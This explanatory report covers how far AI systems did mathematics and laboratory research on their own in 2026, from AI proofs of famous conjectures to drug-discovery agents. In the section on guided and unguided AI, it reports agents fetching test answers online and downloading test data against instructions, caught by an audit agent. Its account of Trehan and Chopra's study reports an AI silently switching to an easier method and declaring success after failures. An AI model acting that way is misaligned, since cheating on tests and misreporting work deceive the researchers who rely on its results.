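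If Cotra is right about a tenfold gain in labor, then by Amdahl's law the work researchers still do themselves takes at most a tenth of the time their whole job used to take. With a fourfold gain, it takes at most a quarter. In either case, researchers are already handing over many of the smaller decisions along with the typing, and their remaining work is closer to setting goals and approving results.

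The evidence for AI is weakest on the decisions humans still make. In Anthropic's test of choosing the next research step, Claude beat researchers who had taken a wrong turn 51% of the time at first and 64% about five months later, but it seldom beat a good choice. Claude improved much more slowly at choosing next steps, the skill that makes a researcher autonomous, than at making code run faster.

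METR saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next twelve months, but it said its view of these bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment and that it might be missing some. Human direction could be one of them. Anthropic will publish its automation figures regularly, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026), and plans to let evaluators from several outside organizations work inside the company and monitor them. If Claude comes to lead half the work and the speedup stays at about twofold, likely reasons would be the few decisions that people still make and a shortage of computing power for experiments.

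## What does mathematics show about human-directed and autonomous AI?

Mathematics is the clearest test of how much AI can do without people. It doesn't require growing cells or recruiting patients, so the main limit on its speed is the hours that people spend directing the work. Success is also easier to judge, because a proof is either right or wrong and a computer can often check it, whereas METR had to infer AI's contribution to AI research from benchmark scores and interviews.

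The usual checker is Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics. A person writes the theorem in Lean, an AI writes the proof, and Lean confirms that each step follows from the ones before. The person then has to read only the theorem and the definitions it uses. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that for one AI proof from October 2026, the paper ran to 199 pages and the Lean statement took nine lines.

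Mathematicians stated the famous open problems long ago, so the human share of finding a proof can fall close to zero. Any gain from autonomy should therefore appear in mathematics earlier than in other sciences.

### From assistant to solver

In 2025 mathematicians mostly used AI as an assistant. Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and colleagues tried 67 problems on AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that writes programs and keeps improving the best ones. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known answer for 23 problems, matched it for 36 and fell short on eight. The mathematicians wrote the prompts and found that encouragement such as "You can do this" seemed to help, though they didn't know why. Gómez-Serrano thought an expert might have reached any one of the results in a few months. AlphaEvolve's advantage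 was that one tool could cover so many areas.

The next testing ground was the problems of Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who posed thousands of them. A website run by the mathematician Thomas Bloom lists about 1,000. The Decoder reports that, by Tao's count, mathematicians had solved about 380 of these by September 2025, and that roughly 50 more were solved in early 2026. People solved some of those 50, AI solved others, and some solutions combined work by both, so the number is poor evidence of AI autonomy.

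A stronger case came on May 20, 2026. In 1946, Erdős had conjectured an upper limit on how many pairs of points in a set on a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and an OpenAI model found arrangements that exceed it. According to OpenAI, the key ingredients came from algebraic number theory, a field far from the original question. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, called it "the unique interesting result produced autonomously by AI so far" in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*. Within weeks, mathematicians had substantially improved on the model's result, according to Quanta Magazine.

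Over the summer the prompts became simpler. Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, told Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis and left the mathematical choices to the model. The hypothesis, from 1859, is that all the important "zeros" of a certain function, the inputs at which it equals zero, lie on a single line. This would imply that the number of primes up to any point stays very close to a known estimate. Claude failed to prove the hypothesis, but Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that Claude raised the share of these zeros proven to lie on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%.

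Sumner needed no expertise to choose the problem, since it was the most famous one available. In August OpenAI also published ten results, including the first example of a kind of infinite group that mathematicians had long sought. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI credits its system with the arguments and its staff with help on the manuscripts and Lean versions. The failures are less visible, but Noam Brown of OpenAI said that the company had tried other major problems without success (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*).

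One of those may have been the Navier–Stokes problem, which an OpenAI model solved in September. The problem concerns the equations that describe moving fluids and is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. According to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, the company began training the model on August 28, and by September 21 the model had solved Navier–Stokes and more than 100 other long-standing problems. The origin of the Navier–Stokes strategy is disputed. The mathematicians Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster were working on a rival proof, and rumors about where OpenAI's proof came from circulated before the announcement. OpenAI denied all the allegations, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*.

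### The October release

On October 6, OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems. It had posed about 4,000 problems to the model. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. The average result took as much computing as roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro use, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost of that computing at $100 to $1,000.

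OpenAI says it fully solved 63% of the 372 problems, or about 234, and proved special cases of another 27%. The full solutions amount to 6% of the problems it tried. If a failed attempt cost as much as a successful one, each full solution cost between about $1,700 and $17,000 in computing. A 6% success rate is therefore good enough when attempts are this cheap and a computer can reject many of the wrong answers.

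The most important result for theoretical computer science was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture is that, for systems of equations that each link two unknowns, finding a solution that satisfies just 1% of the equations is NP-hard even when some solution satisfies 99%, meaning that probably no fast method exists. The model also proved that L = BPL, as computer scientists had long expected. This means that randomness adds no power to computers with very little memory. But Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, notes that the model's answer to a question about quantum computers he had helped to pose in 2007 was the opposite of what most experts had predicted.

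Dana Moshkovitz has worked on the Unique Games Conjecture since about 2009. After a first look at the proof, she told her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, that the paper was so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help. But the proof also contained a completely new kind of code (a way of encoding information so that errors show up), unlike the codes earlier researchers had tried. This counts against the idea that AI can only recombine existing methods, at least for this proof.

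The results were checked faster than they were understood. About 42% of them came with complete Lean proofs. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three of the papers and repaired fourteen, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for work at the frontier of mathematics. Aaronson (2026) wrote in a late November post, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, that no AI result with a Lean proof had yet needed to be retracted, while several without one had.

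People still have to make sure that Lean is checking the right theorem. In *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), the computer scientist Bill Gasarch points out that an error in translating a theorem into code could lead Lean to verify a different statement from the one intended. When Leech and colleagues wrote on October 10, nobody had confirmed that the coded statements in the release matched the originals. This check is much easier when the statement is short.

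Explaining the Unique Games proof took a group of leading experts several weeks. Moshkovitz spent nearly all her time on it, working with Subhash Khot (who proposed the conjecture), Johan Håstad, Dor Minzer and others, and with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On November 4 she gave a three-hour public lecture. According to Aaronson (2026, *More podcasts, conversations, talks*), the lecture covers the new code and how it avoids the obstacles that stopped earlier attempts, but doesn't reach the "soundness" analysis, a central part of the proof. The experts used AI heavily, as a human-directed tool for understanding what another AI had done.

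### Yang–Mills and the Riemann hypothesis

On October 26, OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof about quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force. The proof shows that the pure form of the theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions, which is half of another Millennium Prize Problem. The other half, the "mass gap", was still open in late November, according to *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Dan Kagan-Kans, November 2026).

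In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, November 2026), a committee of five outside experts accepted the proof but said that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work it rests on. Human mathematicians also build on earlier work, but their citations let readers see what is new. Without proper credit, readers may think AI invented a proof's strategy when it followed an existing human one, and a forecaster would draw different conclusions from the two cases.

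On November 20, Anthropic mathematician Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. He released 17.4 million lines of Lean code, probably more than people have ever written in the language, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). The next day, independent mathematicians confirmed every step with several proof-checking programs.

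Alpöge seems to have directed this work much more closely than OpenAI directed its October results. By his account, summarized in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he started with an easier version of the problem, then steered Claude toward a setting where he hoped to combine two ideas. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. This is one participant's recollection, and he works for the company that makes Claude, but if it is accurate, the most famous of these results did not come from the most autonomous method.

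Alpöge also tried to produce a version that people could read. It passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). Aaronson expects that mathematicians will need years to work out the ideas for themselves.

There may also be a human proof. Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote a 900-page draft without AI and shared it with other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement. They are still checking it. If it is correct, AI brought this theorem forward by very little.

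The table sets out how people and AI divided the work. "Not public" marks gaps in what the companies have disclosed.

| Result | Who chose the problem | Who supplied the strategy | How long the AI worked alone | Who checked and explained it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance conjecture, May 2026 | Erdős posed it; OpenAI gave it to the model | AI | Not public | OpenAI checked it first; outside mathematicians then explained and improved it |
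| October release as a whole, including L = BPL | OpenAI, from about 4,000 open problems | Mostly AI, from one prompt; OpenAI published the prompts for ten results | Average equal to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing | Lean for 42%; experts are working through the rest |
| Unique Games Conjecture, October 2026 | Khot posed it; OpenAI gave it to the model | AI, including a new code | Not public for this proof | Lean; Moshkovitz, Khot and others are explaining it with AI help |
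| Yang–Mills existence, October 2026 | A Millennium Prize Problem; OpenAI took it up | Not public; it rests partly on earlier human work | Not public | Computer check and five outside experts |
| Riemann hypothesis, November 2026 | Alpöge | Alpöge and Claude together | Not public | Several proof-checking programs; nobody has explained it fully yet |

The column on working time matters most for forecasts, but it has the most gaps. Most of the October agents' problems needed only a few hours of computing. The agents made the decisions within each problem, but people still directed the research program and gave them each new problem.

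Autonomy mainly let OpenAI cover more problems. Alpöge could steer Claude through one very hard problem, but steering it through 4,000 would have taken about 80 years of work, at one week of a mathematician's time per problem.

### Has discovery sped up overall?

A few spectacular results do not prove that a whole field is moving faster. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) used long-running counts of discoveries in three fields to look for a change of pace around January 2026. It found a sharp acceleration in finding software vulnerabilities, some acceleration in mathematics and no clear change in improving algorithms. AI agents gathered the data, and METR warns that it probably still contains mistakes.

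The vulnerability figures rose the most. The last column adjusts for 2026 being incomplete.

| Software | Vulnerabilities in 2025 | In 2026 so far | Annual pace compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL, an encryption library | 6 | 39 by August 5 | About 11 times |
| cURL, a data-transfer program | 9 | 36 by June 24 | About 8 times |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by August 4 | About 2.8 times |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by August 11 | About 2.5 times |

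AI clearly found many of the vulnerabilities in OpenSSL and cURL. At least 18 of the OpenSSL discoveries and 15 of those in cURL came from AI or from AI security firms. Only 11% of the Firefox discoveries and 1.3% of Microsoft's carry any AI credit, so most of the rise has no recorded cause. In the first half of 2026, the number of published vulnerabilities rose by 45% on the previous six months, while the number that attackers were known to have exploited rose by 10%. Attackers often exploit vulnerabilities months or years later, so that gap may close.

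Researchers posted 743 combinatorics papers in July, twice the monthly average for 2025. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) examined papers from across the sciences in June and found no increase in the number of theorems, figures or tables per paper. Because more papers need not mean more mathematical progress, METR also looked at lists of open problems that mathematicians drew up before AI could solve them. From 2019 to 2025, researchers resolved just under two problems a year from a list of 100 by the mathematician Ben Green. Between the end of 2025 and mid-August 2026, they resolved two more and half of a third, about twice the old pace. AI was responsible for one and a half of these two and a half, but the numbers are too small to support a precise estimate of the speedup.

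METR saw no clear change of pace in any of seven series tracking algorithms, which included the speed of training a small language model and the strength of the chess program Stockfish. This is puzzling because computers can score algorithms automatically, so AI ought to do well at improving them. METR suggests that people may have spent far more on AI for finding vulnerabilities, that the problems may be harder for AI, or that companies may be keeping their best algorithms secret.

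The autumn results have made part of this note outdated. METR found no acceleration in the theory of matrix multiplication, where researchers try to lower an exponent that measures how the work grows as the matrices get larger. Six improvements after 2010 had together reduced it by 0.0024, to about 2.371. Less than eight weeks after METR published, OpenAI's October release lowered it to 2.25, a reduction about 50 times as large. METR also noted that mathematicians had solved only one Millennium Prize Problem since 2000, but AI has since solved two, and half of a third.

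That doesn't settle the puzzle about practical algorithms. In an October 9 update to *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, though he expected some uses to follow once people understood the new ideas.

### Questions, theories and understanding

People posed every problem in the table, so the AI systems did not have to decide which problems were worth solving. Posing a good problem takes a lot of research. Somebody has to notice that a question is important, make it precise, and often show what would follow from the answer. Mathematicians have written hundreds of papers and books on the consequences of the Riemann hypothesis without having a proof of it.

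Mathematics also involves building new theories, and the evidence on that is mixed. Tao told Patel in March that mathematicians prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because they are fairly sure that a proof needs a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Alpöge's proof is so long and rough that Williams thinks nobody can yet tell whether it contains either. The Unique Games proof does contain something new. But Leech and colleagues quote a reaction that calls the originality of the October release's best-known number theory result "nothing much", and the paper on that result describes its contribution as making two existing methods work together.

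Human understanding is already lagging behind. If each of the 372 October results needed four experts for a month, roughly what the Unique Games proof took, understanding all of them would take about 124 years of expert work. Most are easier than the Unique Games proof, and mathematicians as a whole could do that much work once. But few people are expert enough for each result, and new results kept arriving. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both published proofs on November 23 that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. Growth models account for such duplicated work with the exponent λ.

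The lag may not slow progress, because AI may not need people to understand its results before it can use them. Leech and colleagues note that four other papers in the October release cite the new zeta-function result. The proof that no algorithm can decide whether any given equation has a solution in fractions depends on two more results from the same release. AI was already building on its own work before people had confirmed it. This is faster than waiting for readers, but an error in one paper could spread to the others wherever Lean has not checked them.

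Mathematicians are trying to keep people involved. AGMAI, an independent group of nine mathematicians that advises AI companies on releasing results, has made the long-term prospects for deep human understanding one of its main concerns. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, now requires a video of an author explaining each paper. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), its committee says AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The conference also limits authors to five submissions each and publishes the submissions with the authors' names. Even so, *STOC 2027 Submissions* (November 2026) lists 1,665 papers, compared with about 800 in each of the two previous years. The video requirement may improve understanding, but it also adds work to each submission that AI cannot fully do for the author.

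Mathematics depends on people to choose questions and explain answers, but fewer may be available to do this in future. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, October 2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen in the previous couple of months. Almost all of them answered before the October 6 release, so the survey doesn't capture their reaction to the largest results. It also measures expectations rather than actual departures, and people who feel discouraged may have been more likely to respond.

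### Which forecasts the record supports

The people who expected AI to make rapid progress in mathematics were right, and many experts were too cautious. Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. In January 2026, Gasarch thought the Unique Games Conjecture was 10 to 20 years away. According to Williams, a panel of skilled forecasters gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium Prize Problem by the end of the year. Proving unsolved theorems is one of the tests in Amodei's definition of powerful AI, and AI now passes it. Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and gave the speed of progress in mathematics as a major reason.

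The record so far fits MacAskill and Moorhouse's expectation that mathematics and computer science could advance much faster than other fields, although they measure productivity gains rather than how quickly famous problems are solved. The record also counts against any forecast in which people must supply every new idea. In Liang's model, human effort comes from decisions that AI cannot guess, and when the goal is an exact theorem, the AI has almost nothing to guess about what people want.

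Narayanan and Kapoor can also claim support, because AI has done best where answers are easy to verify, and because the results have no practical use yet. They expect slow effects, which is consistent with everything that happened in the autumn, but they did not predict that mathematics itself would change this quickly.

AI's record in mathematics carries over best to work that resembles a well-posed mathematical problem. Finding software vulnerabilities is one example, because a program either breaks or it doesn't. METR found the sharpest acceleration there. Williams suggests that the kind of intelligence needed for the Riemann hypothesis may not extend far beyond abstract areas such as mathematics and coding. METR's algorithm data partly support this caution, since progress had not clearly sped up by August even on tasks that run on a computer and have a score.

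In laboratory science, attempts are expensive and results cannot be checked instantly. OpenAI succeeded with about one problem in 17, which is affordable when each attempt costs a few hundred dollars and a computer can identify the correct answers. If an AI had the same success rate with new treatments, a laboratory would have to test about 17 candidates in animals for every one that worked. One round of tests might take four months, and the failed tests would cost money too. Better predictions could reduce failures, but no equivalent of Lean can confirm that a treatment works without testing it.

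## What have AI systems done in laboratory science, and how much did humans direct?

AI systems have done parts of every step of a laboratory project, from the question and hypothesis through the experiment and analysis to the written report, but in the best-known cases people chose the question and did most of the physical work. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) calls an AI system a co-scientist if people still specify the problem, operate the instruments, carry out the experiments or interpret the results. By that definition, Google, FutureHouse and OpenAI have all built co-scientists, although FutureHouse has sometimes called its own "autonomous".

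### Google's Co-Scientist

Google's AI co-scientist, now called Co-Scientist, is a group of AI agents built on Gemini 2.0. After a scientist describes a research goal, some agents propose hypotheses and others criticize them. The system compares the proposals in a tournament, develops the winners further, and returns a ranked list of ideas, which people then have to test.

Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes Co-Scientist's most famous success. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, and his team had spent most of a decade working out how a family of superbugs spreads antibiotic resistance, but had not published the answer. Within two days, Co-Scientist offered five explanations and ranked theirs first: the superbugs pick up tails from viruses and use them to enter new host species.

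This was a fair test of whether the system could guess the answer, which was not in any paper. But Penadés had chosen and described the problem after years of work on it, and his team could recognize the right explanation only because it had already done the experiments. An early hint would have saved the team the time it spent on wrong ideas, though the team would still have had to prove the right one.

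A study of liver fibrosis had a better control: drugs chosen by a human expert. Gary Peltz, a geneticist at Stanford University, was looking for existing drugs that might stop the scarring that leads to cirrhosis. He asked Co-Scientist for three candidates and chose two himself for their prominence in research on the disease. His laboratory tested all five on live human liver cells. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that neither of Peltz's drugs helped, while two of Co-Scientist's three blocked the scarring and also helped liver cells regenerate.

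However, five drugs is a small sample. If exactly two of them work, a random split into groups of three and two would put both in the larger group 30% of the time. Co-Scientist was also compared with a single scientist.

### FutureHouse's Robin and Kosmos

Robin, from the non-profit FutureHouse, does more of the work than Co-Scientist because it also analyzes the data. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) gave the system the name of a disease, dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. Robin reviewed 151 papers and proposed ten possible mechanisms, each with a laboratory test. An AI judge compared these in pairs, and the winning idea was to help cells at the back of the eye swallow and clear away waste. Robin then reviewed about 400 papers and ranked 30 existing drugs that might do this.

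People then ran the experiments to test the top five drugs. Robin had suggested feeding the cells fluorescent fragments of light-sensing cells, but the researchers used beads because those were available. They uploaded the results with a prompt that named the kind of analysis they wanted, and Robin's data agent, Finch, found that one of the drugs worked. Robin suggested a follow-up experiment to see which genes the drug switched on. It then proposed more drugs, and people tested ten of them. The best was ripasudil, which is approved in Japan to treat glaucoma.

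Finch calculated that cells given ripasudil swallowed 7.5 times as much as cells given only the solvent, while a human analysis of the same data gave 1.75 times. Analysts have to decide which cells to count, and Ghareeb and colleagues note that human scientists also differ on this. Both analyses found that the drug helps, but a fourfold difference in the size of the effect could easily change which drug a company pays to develop.

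The reported comparison was with the solvent, not with drugs that biologists had picked. The experiment therefore shows that Robin can find a drug that works in cells, but not that it does so faster or more often than people. Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2026) say in *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* that the version published in *Nature* in May 2026 adds tests in cells from human donors and a second drug, KL001, which acts on the cells' daily rhythm.

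Claims about Robin's speed cover only the desk work. BestHub's *Robin Integrates 550 Papers in 30 min* says the workflow takes under two hours, about 200 times as fast as doing it by hand, but does not list bench work among the steps. The figures are also inconsistent, because that speedup implies at most about 400 hours by hand, while the article says reading the papers alone would take a person more than 800.

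*Nature* published papers on Co-Scientist and Robin together, and both teams expect a scientist to stay in the loop, according to Nature Asia. Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) notes that both teams showed only biological data and mostly simple hypotheses, of the form "this drug will work for that". For results like these, *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) recommends claiming only that the system proposed candidates with "in vitro support in expert-guided settings", meaning they worked in lab-dish tests guided by experts.

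Kosmos, a later FutureHouse system, runs for longer without human input. A scientist supplies an objective and a dataset, and Kosmos decides what to investigate, runs the analyses and writes a report. The scientist sees the findings only at the end. Kosmos does no bench work. Bisht and colleagues note that people still specified the problem, provided the data and defined success.

### Robot laboratories

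Robots can do the bench work that people did for Robin. In an early example, a "Robot Scientist" independently identified the functions of yeast genes, according to *The more you automate, the less you see*.

The A-Lab, run by the University of California, Berkeley and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, makes and tests materials. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* describes robots working with an AI agent that interprets each result and proposes the next round of experiments. This makes the A-Lab more autonomous than Robin within a project.

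People still decide what counts as a better material. Bisht and colleagues give the example of solid battery electrolytes, which carry charge between a battery's two ends. An AI system can search for the material that conducts best, but a good electrolyte must also be stable and cheap to manufacture, and someone has to judge which of these properties is limiting batteries.

Another robot laboratory improved proteins by letting a machine-learning model choose which variants to measure next. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* describes the laboratory and says there is little evidence for this kind of closed loop in medicine. A useful control would give a human team the same robots and budget, to separate the value of the AI's choices from that of the automation.

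### OpenAI's protein designs

In November 2026 OpenAI reported that its general-purpose GPT-6 models could design proteins by reasoning and writing code, a job biologists usually give to specialized models. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported evidence that the designed proteins bound to five targets in laboratory tests. A protein that binds to a chosen target can sometimes block it, which is how many drugs work.

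GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins, specialized models supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which designs to test, and the company Onava made and tested them. Of 322 designs, 35 (10.9%) bound their targets. Eighteen of the 35 bound the same target, the immune protein IL-17A, and only one bound TrkA, according to oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026).

凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) compares the 10.9% with the 19% reported in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialized protein-design model. Those were separate experiments, so the comparison is rough. In a computer test of designing proteins around a fixed feature, OpenAI's best internal model succeeded 43.7% of the time and RFdiffusion 27.8%, but nobody has checked those designs in a laboratory.

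A second round of tests had much higher success rates because the models started from proteins that already worked, which is much easier than inventing new ones. The models rewrote the binding loops of six nanobodies (small antibodies), and 70% of the 182 new versions bound their target. They also redesigned fragments of five antibody drugs, and 66% of the 272 new versions still bound their targets.

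The designs show that a general model can do specialist work under direction, and that scientists can tell it in plain language where a protein should go and what shape it should have. They provide little evidence about autonomy. Binding is also only an early step, and a protein must still be tested to see whether it is stable and safe and does anything useful in the body.

| System | Question | Hypothesis or design | Experiment | Analysis | Write-up | Control or comparison |
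|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-Scientist, liver fibrosis | Peltz | AI | Peltz's laboratory | Peltz's laboratory | Peltz's team | Two drugs that Peltz chose |
| Robin, eye disease | People chose the disease | AI; people chose how many drugs to test | People | AI, prompted by people | People, with figures from Robin | Solvent only |
| Kosmos | People, who also supply the data | AI | None | AI | AI | Differs by project |
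| A-Lab | People | AI proposes each round | Robots | AI | Unstated | Unstated |
| GPT-6 protein binders | People | GPT-6.2 and specialized models | Onava | Unstated | Unstated | RFdiffusion's published rate, from a separate experiment |

### Guided and unguided AI on the same task

Unlike these projects, *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) ran the same system with and without a scientist's guidance, though only on a computer. In each round, AI agents test one hypothesis by themselves, including searching the literature, writing code and analyzing data. Between rounds, a scientist studies the results and selects, edits or replaces the next hypothesis. The system can also run autonomously, picking its own hypotheses.

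The task was to predict how changes to a protein's amino acids affect its function, as recorded in 217 existing sets of laboratory measurements. The score is a correlation, where 1 means a perfect ranking of the changes. The system scored 0.551 with a scientist steering it and 0.531 without one. The steered version did better on 134 of the 217 sets. Among 113 methods, it ranked second and the autonomous version third.

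The scientist's main contribution was one strategic choice, to learn the effects of mutations directly from the data, whereas the autonomous run had blended the predictions of existing models. The gain from guidance was statistically significant but small, and some of the gain could be due to chance because the comparison involved one scientist and apparently one run of each kind.

On another task, classifying variable stars, the autonomous mode reached 86.2% accuracy, compared with 85.1% for Kosmos and 83.6% for models built on features that experts designed by hand. Unguided AI can evidently do very well when it can check its progress against a score.

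An AI system can also raise its score by cheating. Queen and colleagues excluded Kosmos from the protein task because it had fetched the test's answers from the internet. An earlier autonomous run of their own system had also downloaded test data, against instructions. They discovered this with an "audit agent", an AI that can read the full record of the research and answer a scientist's questions about it. They then went back to a point before the download, blocked the route it had used, and reran the later rounds. Without the audit, they might have published a result inflated by the test data, which would have been much worse than losing 0.02 of correlation.

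Queen and colleagues also tested whether audit agents help people check AI's work. They planted errors in a paper that the system had written and gave eight reviewers an hour to find them. Four reviewers had only the paper and the code, and the other four also had an audit agent and the research records. The group with audit agents found 14 planted errors, counting each reviewer's finds separately, and the other group found one.

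That is the source of the claim that scientists with audit agents find 14 times as many valid errors. The evidence that the audit group found more is convincing, but the ratio is fragile, because one more find in the other group would have halved it. Only the audit group could see the agents' logs, and some of the planted errors may have misrepresented those logs, so the test cannot separate the value of the AI helper from the value of the logs. More than half of the audit group's 33 reported problems did not match a planted error, although some of those may have been real.

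In another project, an astronomer steered the system through 16 rounds to build a model that picks out nearby galaxies from images and brightness data. The AI trained 190 versions, or about 12 for each decision the astronomer made between rounds. The best version ranked nearby galaxies above distant ones 97.1% of the time, compared with 95.1% for an earlier published model. The project had no autonomous run for comparison, but it shows that a few human decisions can direct many experiments when the experiments run on a computer.

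### The case against claims of autonomy

Bisht and colleagues argue that the obstacles to autonomy in the natural sciences come from how developers train and use AI, so more scale and better tools will not remove them. They accept that AI may be autonomous in mathematics, where a proof checker returns a result within seconds. But a calculation about a new battery material can take hours and only roughly indicates whether the material is stable, and making the material can take months.

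AI works best on problems with plenty of data and something to measure, and that attracts scientists to those problems. In a study of 41.3 million papers, scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others, while the range of topics that scientists studied shrank by 4.6%.

AI also learns from published papers, which leave out most failures and much of the practical knowledge scientists gain in the lab. A paper might not mention that a recipe works only with one supplier's chemicals. Training then pushes models toward answers that human raters find familiar. When Bisht and colleagues asked 12 leading models from four providers for hypotheses, the models gave similar ones. Most scientific benchmarks ask for a single answer and never test whether a model revises it after a failed experiment.

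Some of this looks fixable. In a 2016 study that Bisht and colleagues cite, a model trained on chemists' unpublished failures was better than experienced chemists at predicting how to make new crystals. This confirms that the missing knowledge matters and that AI can use it once a laboratory shares its notebooks. The Unique Games proof, which used an entirely new kind of code, is a counterexample to the claim that models cannot depart from consensus, though it comes from a field where a computer could confirm that the unusual idea was right.

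Bisht and colleagues still think real autonomy would be worth having, because a person who approves each step sees a project in pieces. A system that kept a record of its assumptions and the reasons for them could revise an early one when a late result contradicted it. They recommend building that kind of lasting memory, training models against scientific simulations and registering AI-generated hypotheses before anyone tests them.

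Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, tried to make AI do the whole job. They built a chain of six AI agents to go from an idea to a finished machine-learning paper. People narrowed more than 135 source papers to four ideas, after asking the papers' authors which were any good. Three of the four attempts failed:

- **Teaching AI agents to cooperate with unfamiliar partners.** The AI drifted away from the plan and fell back on outdated software it knew from training.
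- **A new planning method for AI that learns a model of its surroundings.** Only 1% of the training had finished when the system hit its time limits. The AI replaced the method with a simpler one, which meant that it was no longer testing the idea.
- **A different way of training such models to process images.** The AI made an error in rebuilding the existing system it needed for comparison, then kept simplifying instead of finding the cause.
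- **Detecting attempts to trick a chatbot into harmful answers.** This one worked. It found that a plausible detection method fails, and a conference that required AI first authors accepted the paper, one of 48 from 254 submissions.

Trehan and Chopra also saw the AI forget earlier decisions, declare success after obvious failures and design weak experiments. People ended most of the failed runs, and they toned down exaggerated claims in the successful paper.

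Four attempts are a small sample, and the models date from 2025. Newer ones probably handle long tasks and software versions much better. The unannounced switch to an easier method would be more worrying in a laboratory, where it could use up months of work and scarce samples before anyone noticed. The poor experimental design is also consistent with Anthropic's finding that Claude rarely improved on a researcher's choice of next step when that choice was good.

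*ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), mostly from Google, is one of the strongest examples of AI doing research with little human direction. The researchers gave the system problems from 107 published machine-learning papers and left the rest to it. The system looked for weaknesses in the best human method, proposed fixes, tested them on a small part of the data and ran the promising ones in full. It then wrote a paper, and other agents reviewed the draft and ran extra experiments in response. The system beat the published method on 86 of the 107 problems, and the average improvement across the project was 25%.

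ScientistTwo's papers also scored higher than the average accepted paper at two leading conferences, but the reviewers were AI systems. When Kapoor and colleagues gave papers by AI agents to human experts, the experts rejected them, although those agents had worked on more open-ended questions. ScientistTwo started each time from a problem that people had judged worth solving, with an existing method to outperform and a metric for comparing the two. Its results are strong evidence that AI can run the middle of a research project by itself when a computer can do the experiments, but they do not test any of Bisht and colleagues' claims about the laboratory.

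### When ideas outrun laboratories

Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines*, based on interviews with ten of its researchers and engineers, argues that AI agents make ideas easy to produce while testing stays slow and expensive. As a small example, Robin proposed 30 drugs in its first round, and people tested five.

The speedup from AI-generated ideas depends on how well anyone can tell good ideas from bad ones. Suppose a laboratory can test 100 candidates a year and 5% of its scientists' ideas would work, giving it five successes. AI then supplies 1,000 ideas of the same quality, of which 50 would work, but the laboratory can still test only 100. If it picks at random, it still gets five successes on average, so there is no speedup. If AI could rank the ideas perfectly, the laboratory would test all 50 good ones and get ten times as many successes. If ranking only doubled the success rate,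 it would get ten successes.

Better ranking also has a limit, because at best every test succeeds. Starting from OpenAI's 10.9% success rate, perfect ranking would yield about nine times as many binding proteins from the same number of tests, and any further gain would require more tests.

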